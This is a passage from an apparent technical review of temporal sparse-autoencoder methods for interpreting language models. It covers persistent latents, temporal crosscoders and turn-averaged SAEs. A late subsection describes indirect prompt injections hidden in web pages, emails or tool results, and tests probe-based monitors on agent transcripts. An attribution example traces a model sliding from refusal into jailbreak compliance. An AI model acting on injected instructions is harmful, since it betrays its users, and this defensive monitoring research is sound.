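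Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. The projection $p_{t,j} = d_j \cdot x_t$ measures how far the activation at token $t$ points along that direction. The empirical persistence of the latent at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau,j} \mid f_{t,j} > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,j}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,j} \mid f_{t,j} > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,j}\,]}.$$

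Suppose the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 at tokens where the latent is active, and 2 at the tokens sixteen places later. Then $R_j(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise remains. A value of 0 means the projection has returned to its average over all tokens.

To measure how much of this comes from the document as a whole, they built a shuffled control by joining sentences from different Pile documents, never putting two sentences from the same document side by side. Each sentence stays intact, so the control keeps local order but loses the shared subject.

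For the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, median persistence was 0.618 at a lag of 1 token, 0.160 at 64 and 0.096 at 512. On Gemma it was 0.042 at 512 tokens. In the control it fell to about zero at long lags. Power-law fits to the decay had exponents of about 0.32 for real documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. Doubling the lag therefore reduces persistence by about 20 percent in real documents and about 46 percent in the control.

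This is good evidence that something about a document remains detectable along a latent's direction for hundreds of tokens, but weaker evidence that the model maintains the feature. The average at lag $\tau$ includes tokens where the latent has fired again. A latent for the word "function" in JavaScript would have positive persistence at 64 tokens because code contains that word often, and the shuffled control would remove this effect too. Averaging only over later tokens where the latent is off would distinguish features that persist from features that recur.

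In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked whether earlier latent values help to rebuild later activations. They froze the SAE and added a correction from the code $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau}),$$

where $w_\tau$ holds one weight per latent and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight of 0.1 means that a latent with the value 5 at the earlier token adds 0.5 of its direction to the later reconstruction. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others. For the control, they refitted the weights using earlier codes from shuffled text while keeping the real activations as targets.

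On Pythia, the correction removed 0.89 percent of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error at a lag of 1 token and 0.22 percent at 32 tokens. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40 percent at 1 token and 0.02 percent at 16. Codes from shuffled text slightly increased the error at every lag, so the gain depends on the document's real history. Between 76 and 91 percent of the fitted weights were positive, so most latents add more of their own direction at the next token.

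The gain is tiny, though. The BatchTopK SAE on Pythia leaves about 7 percent of the variance unexplained, and 0.89 percent of that is about 0.06 percent of the total variance. A per-token SAE loses very little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring its earlier codes, so reconstruction provides only a weak signal for learning memory.

### A state that fades

A Persistent SAE encodes each token in the ordinary way, with BatchTopK, to get a token-wise code $a_t$. It then updates a state $h_t$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the state:

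$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\, h_{t-1,j} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{t,j}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, h_t + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s state that survives to the next token. With $\lambda_j = 0$, the state equals the code and the latent behaves like a per-token SAE latent. Each latent carries forward only its own state, so a reader can trace any entry of the state back to the tokens where that latent fired. The state starts at zero for every training sequence of 256 tokens.

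Writing the recurrence out shows how much each earlier token counts:

$$h_{t,j} = (1-\lambda_j)\big(a_{t,j} + \lambda_j a_{t-1,j} + \lambda_j^2 a_{t-2,j} + \dots\big).$$

This is an exponential moving average. A latent that fires once contributes $(1-\lambda_j)$ times its value at that token. The contribution is then multiplied by $\lambda_j$ at each later token, so it halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens.

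| $\lambda$ | State after firing once with value 10 | Tokens until the contribution halves | Share left after 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.6 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 69 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 693 | 78% |

Luo and colleagues capped the coefficient at 0.999, so every latent's past contributions eventually fade. A latent at the cap would lose only about a fifth of a contribution over a whole training sequence, so during training it would be hard to distinguish from a latent whose contributions never fade.

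The factor $(1-\lambda_j)$ stops the state from growing without limit. If a latent fires at the value 10 on every token, its state approaches 10 for any $\lambda_j$, but a slow latent takes a long time to get there. With $\lambda_j = 0.99$, the state takes 69 tokens to reach 5, and once the topic ends it takes another 69 tokens to fall by half. A slow latent's state therefore lags behind the start of a topic and persists after the topic ends.

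The recurrence allows something close to what the 2024 forum comment proposed, a latent that fires once when the text changes and keeps contributing afterward. In the toy example of "the cell", the biology latent had to contribute 2 at both tokens. With $\lambda = 0.99$, firing once with the value 200 gives a state of 2 at "the" and 1.98 at "cell", so the latent does not need to fire again at "cell". After 200 tokens the state would fall to 0.27, so the latent would have to fire again from time to time. The equations allow an encoder to learn such large values, but the results below suggest that it mostly learned something else.

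### The learned timescales

On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was about 0.44, which gives a half-life of about 0.84 tokens. The median latent therefore loses about 87 percent of its state at each token, and at least 95 percent of latents lose more than half.

Even the slow latents decay quickly. Luo and colleagues call the 164 latents with the highest $\lambda_j$ (the top 1 percent) slow, and the bottom half fast. The five slow latents they describe for Gemma have coefficients from 0.77 to 0.92, or half-lives of 2.7 to 8.1 tokens. Of the five for Pythia, the highest has a coefficient of 0.70 and a half-life of 2 tokens. The others range from 0.37 to 0.48, and three of them are below the reported 95th percentile, although latents in the top 1 percent should all be above it. The examples may come from a different training run.

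The distribution of coefficients seems stable. Five different starting values gave final medians between 0.134 and 0.142. With training sequences of 32 tokens, the median was 0.122 and the 95th percentile 0.394. With 512 tokens they were only slightly higher, at 0.151 and 0.502, so short sequences don't explain why the latents are fast. When the whole dictionary shared one coefficient, it settled near 0.04, almost no memory. Separate coefficients let a minority of latents become slower: the 95th percentile was 0.18 with 100 shared coefficients and 0.44 with one per latent.

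When Luo and colleagues sorted latents into five groups by the coefficient $\lambda_j$, the groups with higher coefficients had higher median persistence $R_j$ at every lag they plotted. The high-level and low-level groups of a T-SAE did not differ clearly on the same measure.

Larger models had slower latents. Across ten models from three families, the rank correlation between parameter count and median coefficient was 0.927. Within the Pythia family, the median rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. One explanation Luo and colleagues offer is that larger models track longer dependencies and use more features to do it. But every SAE had 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, regardless of model size. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which are harder to reconstruct with the same $k$, so reusing earlier latents may help more for that reason alone. Increasing the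 dictionary size and $k$ with model size would test this.

### Reconstruction with a denser state

The sparsity rule applies only to the token-wise code, which has about 22 non-zero entries per token, and not to the state. An entry that has fired never decays exactly to zero, so old contributions accumulate until the state has 475 non-zero entries on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, about 3 percent of the dictionary. The decoder of an ordinary SAE reads about 20 non-zero entries, so a Persistent SAE could reconstruct well just because its decoder reads many more.

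To check this, Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries for each token, set the rest to zero, and measured the FVE again. They had trained all the SAEs on about 500 million tokens. The table also lists the autointerp scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the number of trainable parameters.

| Model | SAE | FVE, all entries | FVE, 20 largest | Entries the decoder reads | Autointerp | Parameters (millions) |
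|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.931 | 0.929 | 19 | 0.91 | 25.2 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.910 | 0.907 | 19 | 0.87 | 25.2 |
| | T-SAE | 0.924 | 0.922 | 19 | 0.89 | 25.2 |
| | TFA | 0.913 | 0.238 | 2,661 | 0.74 | 1,086.4 |
| | Persistent SAE | 0.933 | 0.921 | 476 | 0.93 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.717 | 20 | 0.87 | 75.5 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.707 | 0.694 | 20 | 0.89 | 75.5 |
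| | T-SAE | 0.702 | 0.681 | 20 | 0.86 | 75.5 |
| | TFA | 0.623 | 0.294 | 3,678 | 0.78 | 1,111.6 |
| | Persistent SAE | 0.725 | 0.689 | 560 | 0.89 | 75.5 |

With every entry available, the Persistent SAE reconstructs about as well as BatchTopK and slightly better than the Matryoshka SAE and the T-SAE. With 20 entries it stays within the range of the other SAEs, as Luo and colleagues report, but it loses more than they do. On Gemma it loses 0.036, against 0.012 for BatchTopK, and drops from second to third among the four SAEs. With 40 entries it recovers most of the loss (0.718). So about twenty extra entries help, but the hundreds of smaller ones after them matter little. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the Persistent SAE gains nothing from the extra entries is a little too strong.

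Memory doesn't improve reconstruction over BatchTopK in either model, which fits the tiny gains from the context correction.

The autointerp scores are for the token-wise code, although the decoder takes the state as input. For each SAE, the table gives the best of three scores (all latents, slow latents only and fast latents only), whereas TFA has a single score, for its novel code. The fast latents of the Persistent SAE were the easiest to explain, as expected for latents that respond to short strings.

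### Smooth by construction

Luo and colleagues measured smoothness with the largest-jump score from the T-SAE experiments, where lower is smoother. For a Persistent SAE, the score can be computed from either the state or the token-wise code. The other SAEs scored 0.13 to 0.15.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow latents, state | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow latents, token-wise code | 0.206 | 0.263 |
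| Fast latents, state | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast latents, token-wise code | 0.215 | 0.202 |

The states of the slow latents are far smoother than anything in the other SAEs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this comes partly from the recurrence, which multiplies each new value by $(1-\lambda_j)$ and so shrinks every jump. Before the recurrence, the slow latents are rougher than the latents of the other SAEs. The fast half of the dictionary is also rougher, even after the recurrence. Overall, the Persistent SAE's encoder has learned latents that fire in bursts, which the recurrence then smooths, rather than latents that stay on steadily.

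### What the slow latents encode

The descriptions of slow latents name subjects, which on Gemma include cosmology, ethnic conflict and separatism, and microbes in alpine soils. The fast latents respond to particular strings, such as "all of" or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Luo and colleagues chose these examples from latents with high autointerp scores, so they may not be typical of either group.

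After dividing how often latents fired on each type of word by how common that type was, the researchers also found that the fastest fifth of latents fired more often than expected on nouns, and the slowest fifth on punctuation and conjunctions. Earlier studies found that language models store contextual information at punctuation marks, so a slow latent may be detecting a summary stored there.

To test whether the slow states follow a text's subject, they joined four sentences, one each on biology, physics, business ethics and government, and compared the states at every pair of tokens after subtracting the average state. Average similarity was 0.57 higher within sentences than across them. The gap was 0.14 for the high-level latents of a T-SAE and 0.03 for the slow latents' token-wise codes, so nearly all of the separation comes from averaging over tokens.

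This has the same weakness as the event-boundary tests of TFA, because any moving average makes neighbouring tokens alike. Applying the recurrence with $\lambda = 0.9$ to unrelated vectors would produce a gap of roughly 0.4 for four segments of 30 tokens. The measured gap is larger, but it comes from one spliced sequence, and much of it would appear whatever the latents encoded.

The subject probe is a stronger test. Luo and colleagues joined equal-length pieces of MMLU questions from five subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token, holding out whole source documents for testing. They gave the probe a growing share of the dictionary, starting with the slowest latents, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On Gemma, the slowest 1 percent of latents reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the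 whole dictionary and 0.56 for a random 1 percent. Ranking latents by $\lambda_j$ did nearly as well as ranking them using the subject labels.

Averaging alone can't explain this result, because the random latents pass through the same recurrence. The ranking puts the subject latents near the top without using labels, which is the most useful thing the Persistent SAE does. A T-SAE has no comparable ranking within its high-level group, so a probe limited to 1 percent of the dictionary gets an arbitrary sample of that group. The comparison between the two designs therefore shows the value of ranking the latents more than a difference in what they contain.

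Information about the subject is also spread over several latents. For each latent, the researchers found the eight others that fired within 16 tokens of it most often relative to chance. They then followed a piece of text with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The eight partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, for up to 256 tokens into the new document. The latent itself showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen latents showed none.

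In a further version of the context correction, linking a latent to its partners reduced the error less than linking it to latents with similar decoder directions. The useful past information therefore lies mostly along a latent's own direction, which supports keeping one coefficient per latent in the recurrence instead of letting latents pass activity to their partners.

### Adding a moving average afterwards

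A simpler way to obtain slow states is to average a finished SAE's codes across tokens. Luo and colleagues did this with the BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, keeping its encoder fixed. They tried one version where every latent had the same $\lambda$ and another where each latent learned its own. They also tried refitting the decoder, and the table uses the refitted one. The AUC columns give the subject probe's score for different shares of the dictionary. Each share takes the slowest latents first if the coefficients differ, and takes latents in random order otherwise.

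| Codes | FVE | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, 10% | AUC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Average with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Average with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Average with $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Average with learned $\lambda_j$ | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
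| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Strong averaging ruins the reconstruction because it blurs the word-level latents along with the others. Learned coefficients avoid this, but then the slowest latents hold little information about the subject. Only the Persistent SAE has both good reconstruction and a small set of slow latents that identify the subject. This supports the claim that the encoder and the coefficients need to train together, although the learned averages had far less training (three passes over 890,000 tokens).

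Averaging an ordinary SAE's codes with $\lambda = 0.9$ gives an AUC of 0.91 when the probe uses every latent, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. This result is in the table but missing from the paper's summary. Someone who wants to track the subject of a text and doesn't need to reconstruct the activations would do better with the plain average. The Persistent SAE has the higher AUC when the probe may use only a few latents, but the latents for the fixed averages were taken in random order. Ranking an ordinary SAE's latents by their empirical persistence $R_j$ would also need no labels, and would make the comparison fairer.

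### Against Temporal Feature Analysis

Luo and colleagues left TFA out of their main experiments because its decoder takes the sum of a dense predictable code and a sparse novel one, which makes sparsity hard to compare. In a separate test with the same dictionary size and number of training tokens, TFA had an FVE of 0.91 on Pythia and 0.62 on Gemma, against 0.93 and 0.73 for the Persistent SAE. Keeping only the 20 largest entries of TFA's code reduced its FVE to 0.24 on Pythia and 0.29 on Gemma, which is expected because TFA relies on thousands of entries.

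The difference in size is even larger. A Persistent SAE adds one coefficient per latent, or 16,384 parameters. TFA's attention module adds about 1.07 billion, as many as four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices would have. That makes TFA 43 times the size of an ordinary SAE on Pythia and 15 times on Gemma.

TFA's size also makes the comparison of reconstruction less certain. Lubana and colleagues trained their TFA for Gemma on a billion activations, but the one in this comparison was trained on half as many, and a module with a billion parameters may need the extra data more than an SAE does. A Persistent SAE has one coefficient per latent, which gives readers a ranked list of slow latents to look up. But the coefficients stay fixed after training, so a Persistent SAE cannot take different information from the past at each token, as TFA can. Luo and colleagues name this as a limitation because no latent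 can reset its state when a text changes subject abruptly.

### Monitoring for prompt injection

The last study tests the slow latents on detecting indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or tool result that an AI agent will read. The agent may act on these instructions hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor should still detect the injection then.

Luo and colleagues used transcripts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, in which agents running Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct handled banking, travel and office tasks. They kept transcripts with no injection and those where the agent read an injection but did not carry it out. They dropped the successful attacks because an obvious malicious act, such as a money transfer, would reveal the injection. They ran Gemma-2-2B on each transcript as an outside monitor and encoded its layer 12 activations.

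They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the injected text and applied it unchanged at points up to 350 tokens later. At the injection, the fast latents and the ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal. At later tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the states of the slow latents gave a clearer signal.

The state probably did not carry the injection that far by itself. To still have 10 percent of a contribution after 350 tokens, a latent needs a coefficient of at least 0.993. The slowest Gemma latent among the published examples has a coefficient of 0.918 and would keep less than a trillionth. Unless the slow group contains much slower latents, the same latents must have fired again later in the transcript, either because Gemma's own activations still reflected the injection or because the agent's reply referred to it. In that case, the average would make a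 weak, recurring signal easier to read.

Using one fixed probe also favours slow states. A code may still contain the injection 350 tokens later, but in a form that a probe trained at the injection can't detect. Training a new probe at each distance would show whether the information is lost or just encoded differently.

The researchers then tested whether the probe's directions affect Gemma's verdict. They cut each transcript at a chosen distance after the injection and added a question asking whether to flag it, to be answered yes or no. For each type of SAE, they took the 128 latents that mattered most to the probe and added up their decoder directions, weighted by the probe, to make one vector $v$. They added $v$ to the activation at the last token of the question, or subtracted it, scaled by $\alpha$ so that the change was 10 percent of the activation's length. The effect is

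$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \alpha v) - s(x - \alpha v)\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". A positive value means that pushing the activation towards "injection" makes the monitor more inclined to flag the transcript.

The slow latents' direction had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance. The directions from the BatchTopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE and the T-SAE had effects near or below zero. Luo and colleagues plot the effect but give no number in the text, and they don't report how many verdicts changed from no to yes. The result doesn't establish that the effect is large enough to matter for monitoring. They also didn't try the direction of a probe trained on the raw activations.

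The experiment shows that Gemma uses the direction when it answers the question, but the steady effect over distance isn't evidence that Gemma remembers the injection. The researchers always add the same vector just after the same question, and vary only the amount of transcript before it. This step doesn't use the recurrence. The experiment also concerns only the monitor, since the Llama agent had already finished acting.

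## One sparse code for several tokens: temporal crosscoders, turn-averaged and chunk-level autoencoders

The T-SAE, TFA and the Persistent SAE all produce a code for every token and then relate the codes to one another. Another approach uses one code, a short list of latents, for several tokens, so a topic that runs through them needs to appear only once. Temporal crosscoders do this for a window of neighbouring tokens and still reconstruct each activation separately. Turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs average the activations over a longer span and encode only the average, which loses the order of the tokens.

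### From layers to positions

The crosscoder began as a way to study several layers at once. A language model often carries a feature through many layers, and a separate SAE for each layer would find the same feature again every time. In a research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, computed a single code from the activations at all layers. With $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$, the equations are

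$$f_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\, x_t^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} f_t + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}.$$

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all layers share one code. A latent therefore has a single value across layers and a separate direction in each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that having separate directions mattered, since the directions of most latents changed substantially from layer to layer.

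A temporal crosscoder replaces the layers with the $w$ positions of a window that starts at token $t$:

$$f_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{s=0}^{w-1} W_{\text{enc}}^{(s)}\, x_{t+s} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+s} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(s)} f_t + b_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}.$$

In the toy example of "the cell", the two activations were (2, 3) and (2, −3), and a per-token SAE needed four active latents. A temporal crosscoder with a window of two needs three. The biology latent has direction (1, 0) at both positions. The latent for "the" has direction (0, 1) at the first position and zero at the second, and the noun latent has zero at the first position and (0, −1) at the second.

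### How a window counts sparsity

Whether the biology latent is actually cheaper depends on how the loss counts it. Lindsey and colleagues multiplied each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its directions. In the version for positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s}\|x_{t+s}-\hat{x}_{t+s}\|_2^2 + \beta \sum_i f_{t,i} \sum_{s} \big\|d_i^{(s)}\big\|_2,$$

where $d_i^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $i$ at place $s$. The biology latent has the value 2 and two directions of length 1, so its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate per-token codes would also pay 2 + 2 = 4. With this penalty, a feature that persists gets no discount at all.

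Lindsey and colleagues also describe a variant that uses the square root of the sum of squared lengths, which gives the biology latent a penalty of 2√2, or about 2.8. A rule that limits the number of active latents per window, as BatchTopK would, counts the latent once however long the window is. Over a window of five tokens, a persistent latent therefore counts 5 times as much as the same latent at a single token under the sum of lengths, about 2.2 times as much under the square-root variant, and the same under a limit on active latents.

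How active latents are counted affected their results for layers. Their loss counts a latent again at every layer, and by that measure crosscoders needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to do equally well. When they counted each latent once for the whole model, the crosscoder gave a far more compact description. The same choice arises for token positions. A crosscoder with 20 active latents per five-token window averages four per token, while a per-token SAE with $k = 20$ uses 100 over the same window. Before comparing them, one has to decide whether to match the number of active latents per code or the total over the window.

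A window also makes the dictionary larger and less flexible. With five positions and 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the matrices would have about 377 million entries, against 75 million for a per-token SAE. Because a latent's directions differ by position, the dictionary needs five latents to represent the word "the" wherever it occurs in the window, while a per-token SAE needs only one.

A temporal crosscoder keeps the order of tokens inside the window, since each latent has a separate direction for each position. But a latent has only one value per window, and training fixes how its effect is spread across the positions. If a topic ends after the third of five tokens, a latent for a topic that spans the window still adds its directions to the last two, and other latents have to correct the error. The code shows that the topic was present in the window, but finding roughly where it stopped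 requires comparing neighbouring windows.

### TempBench and backtracking

*Crosscoding Through Time*, the paper that introduced temporal crosscoders, also introduced TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks that test dictionaries on structure spanning several tokens. (A 2025 paper also called *Crosscoding Through Time* applies crosscoders to checkpoints saved during pretraining.) According to the abstract, temporal crosscoders outperformed both conventional and temporal designs in both synthetic settings and two of the four real ones, and no other current design won in as many settings. The same researchers designed the method and the benchmark, so an independent test on these tasks would carry more weight.

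The abstract reports that temporal crosscoders detected backtracking, in which a reasoning model gives up one approach and returns to an earlier point, at a 40 percent higher rate than conventional SAEs, and were 15 percent more effective at inducing it. A window of tokens suits this behaviour because a change of plan involves both earlier and later text, and may not show in any single token.

The size of the gain is hard to judge without the underlying rates. If conventional SAEs detected half of all cases, "40 percent higher" would most naturally mean that temporal crosscoders detected 70 percent, but it could mean 90. Both backtracking figures also compare temporal crosscoders only with conventional SAEs, so they don't show whether a T-SAE or TFA would have detected backtracking equally well.

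*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) had already used crosscoders on a related problem. It trained them to find latents that affect whether a reasoning model produces the word "wait", a common sign of backtracking, and then steered the model with those latents. It also noted that a crosscoder can span layers, models or context positions.

### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use a much larger unit, a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn $T$ of $|T|$ tokens, they compute the mean activation and train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct it:

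$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\|_2^2.$$

The mean has the same number of entries as a single activation, so the SAE itself needs no changes.

Averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and shrinks the rest. In the toy example, the mean of (2, 3) and (2, −3) is (2, 0), which is the biology latent alone. In a turn of 168 tokens, about the average in Der and colleagues' training data, a latent that fires once with the value 5 adds 0.03 times its direction to the mean, while a topic latent that has the value 2 on every token adds 2 times its direction. They compare this to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing part of a signal. Word-level features don't vanish entirely, because a common word occurs many times in a turn and the latent for a distinctive word can have a large value.

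The mean doesn't depend on the order of the activations. It still keeps some information about word order, because each activation depends on the words before it. But the code can't show where in the turn something happened, and it has about 128 active latents whether the turn is a five-word reply or a long essay.

Der and colleagues trained their dictionaries at layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 latents and $k = 128$, on replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. They also tried two hybrids. The decoupled version trains one SAE on the turn's mean and another on what each token adds to it. The nested version is a single SAE in which the first half of the latents must also reconstruct the mean:

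$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_t))\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|\bar{x} - \text{dec}_{0:h}(\text{enc}(\bar{x})_{0:h})\|_2^2.$$

This resembles a Matryoshka loss, except that the small reconstruction is trained to match the turn's mean. The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the activations' average squared length. Lower is better, and always predicting zero would score 1.

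| Dictionary | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single-token activations worse than predicting zero would, so running the trained dictionary over each token can't reliably locate a feature. The nested SAE loses little on either single tokens or turn averages, so it is the natural choice for someone who needs both.

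### What turn-averaged latents describe

One example Der and colleagues chose is a reply that gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE activated a latent described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token SAE had latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. Being wrong looks like a property of the whole reply, which no single token would reveal. However, the latent's top examples are wrong answers to almost the same puzzle, so it may only detect the puzzle, which chatbots usually get wrong. Checking whether the latent also activates on correct answers to the same puzzle would distinguish the two explanations.

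For a larger test, they had a language model summarise each of 2,000 held-out replies in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and compared the summaries with the descriptions of each dictionary's active latents. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they combined the codes within a turn by summing each latent's values or taking the largest. In the matching test, a judge had to pick the right text out of ten using only the latents' descriptions. In the coverage test, the judge saw two lists of descriptions and chose the one that described the reply more completely. The final column gives the average similarity between each summary field and its three closest descriptions, measured with a text-embedding model.

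| Latents | Correct matches out of ten texts | Coverage comparisons won | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, largest value | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, largest value | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Turn-averaged latents rank third in matching but first in coverage, while the other four rows keep the same order in both columns. Turn-averaged latents describe a reply more completely, but per-token latents are better at telling it apart from other replies, because rare words and phrases make a text unique. The size of the loss in matching shows how much detail averaging removes.

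The coverage results are less secure than the matching results because they depend on the judge. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to fix its format, the same model picked turn-averaged latents 49.1 percent of the time, which is about chance. A smaller model picked them 82.7 percent of the time with this technique and 62.7 percent without it. The prompts for the describing model also differed, showing whole turns for turn-averaged latents and highlighted tokens for per-token latents, so descriptions of turn-averaged latents were more likely to sound like a summary of a reply. On embedding similarity, which doesn't need a judge, turn-averaged latents beat summed per-token latents by only 0.016.

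The descriptions also fit a latent's strongest activations much better than its typical ones. In a search for latents linked to harmful personas, one of the top turn-averaged latents was described as role-playing evil characters who promise to fulfil harmful requests. It fired on 19.6 percent of held-out data, while the average latent in such a dictionary fires on about 0.4 percent of turns. A fifth of the conversations are unlikely to contain such role-play. The top turn-averaged latent for hallucination was described as the assistant declining to predict uncertain events, which is close to the opposite behaviour. The per-token dictionary produced similarly loose matches.

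Der and colleagues also encoded whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens as single spans, about 150 times the length of the average training example. For a long investment document, the turn-averaged SAE had latents for macroeconomics that were missing from the per-token list. For a paper on drawing grass in real time, it had latents for computer graphics. The researchers picked these two documents from about 50, so the examples show that the method can work at this length but not how often it does.

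### Attribution between turns

The size of the unit matters most for attribution graphs, which map how active latents at one layer influence latents at later layers and the model's output, as estimated from gradients. In a per-token graph, the number of nodes grows with the length of the text. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active latents at each of four layers, a per-token graph has about 128,000 nodes and a per-turn graph has about 5,000.

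To estimate the effect of latent $A$ in one turn on latent $B$ in the same or a later turn, Der and colleagues compute

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A} a_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A\cdot g_t),$$

where $a_{A,t}$ is the value of latent $A$ at token $t$, $\hat{d}_A$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $B$'s average input over its own turn with respect to the activation at token $t$. For a turn-averaged SAE, $a_{A,t}$ is the same at every token. The graph therefore treats the latent as equally present throughout the turn, even if the text that triggered it was one sentence.

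The main example is a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refuses harmful requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Automatic pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections, and the researchers then picked out a readable part by hand. In that part, the repetitive output at layer 21 traces back to a latent for jailbreak attempts at layer 16, then to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. In the per-token graph, it traces back instead to latents for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", and Der and colleagues found no latent there for detecting adversarial prompts. But their per-token SAE at layer 19 had several latents for jailbreaks, so the difference between the graphs may come from this one conversation, or from the layers in the graph, more than from per-token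 coding in general.

A more controlled test used a system prompt of twelve paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of them. Compared with a neutral request, every question raised the share of attribution from the relevant paragraph, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The rises were about the same for all three kinds of SAE. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the paragraph about showing mathematical steps went from 6.2 to 7.0 percent, still below the 8.3 percent that an even split would give each paragraph. A reader would therefore have to compare that graph with the neutral one to identify the relevant paragraph.

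The researchers then checked the 40 strongest estimated connections between layers in each of 300 conversations by shifting the model's activations along the source latent's direction and measuring the change in the target latent. The direction of the effect matched almost every time for all three SAEs, but the size matched less well for turn-averaged latents than for the others. Reconstruction error also accounted for the largest share of the model's computation in turn-averaged graphs, at every conversation length. It accounted for the smallest share with the nested SAE, which is a good reason to prefer that SAE for building these graphs.

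These checks covered conversations of two, four and six turns, and agreement fell as conversations grew longer. The documents of 24,000 tokens or more appear only in the comparison of active latents, so these results don't show whether attribution stays accurate at that length.

### Chunks and their neighbours

An average over a span can still contain formatting and common words, so a dictionary trained to copy it has some reason to represent them. *Beyond Token Scale* compares that target with one that should discourage such details. The study cuts documents into pairs of adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, of 32 to 512 tokens each. It runs the language model on each chunk separately, so neither contains anything the model learned from reading the other. Call the mean activations $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and write $\ell(u, v) = \|\text{dec}(\text{enc}(u)) - v\|_2^2$ for the error when the SAE reads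 $u$ and tries to produce $v$. Leaving out a fixed rescaling of the activations and the usual correction for dead latents, the losses are

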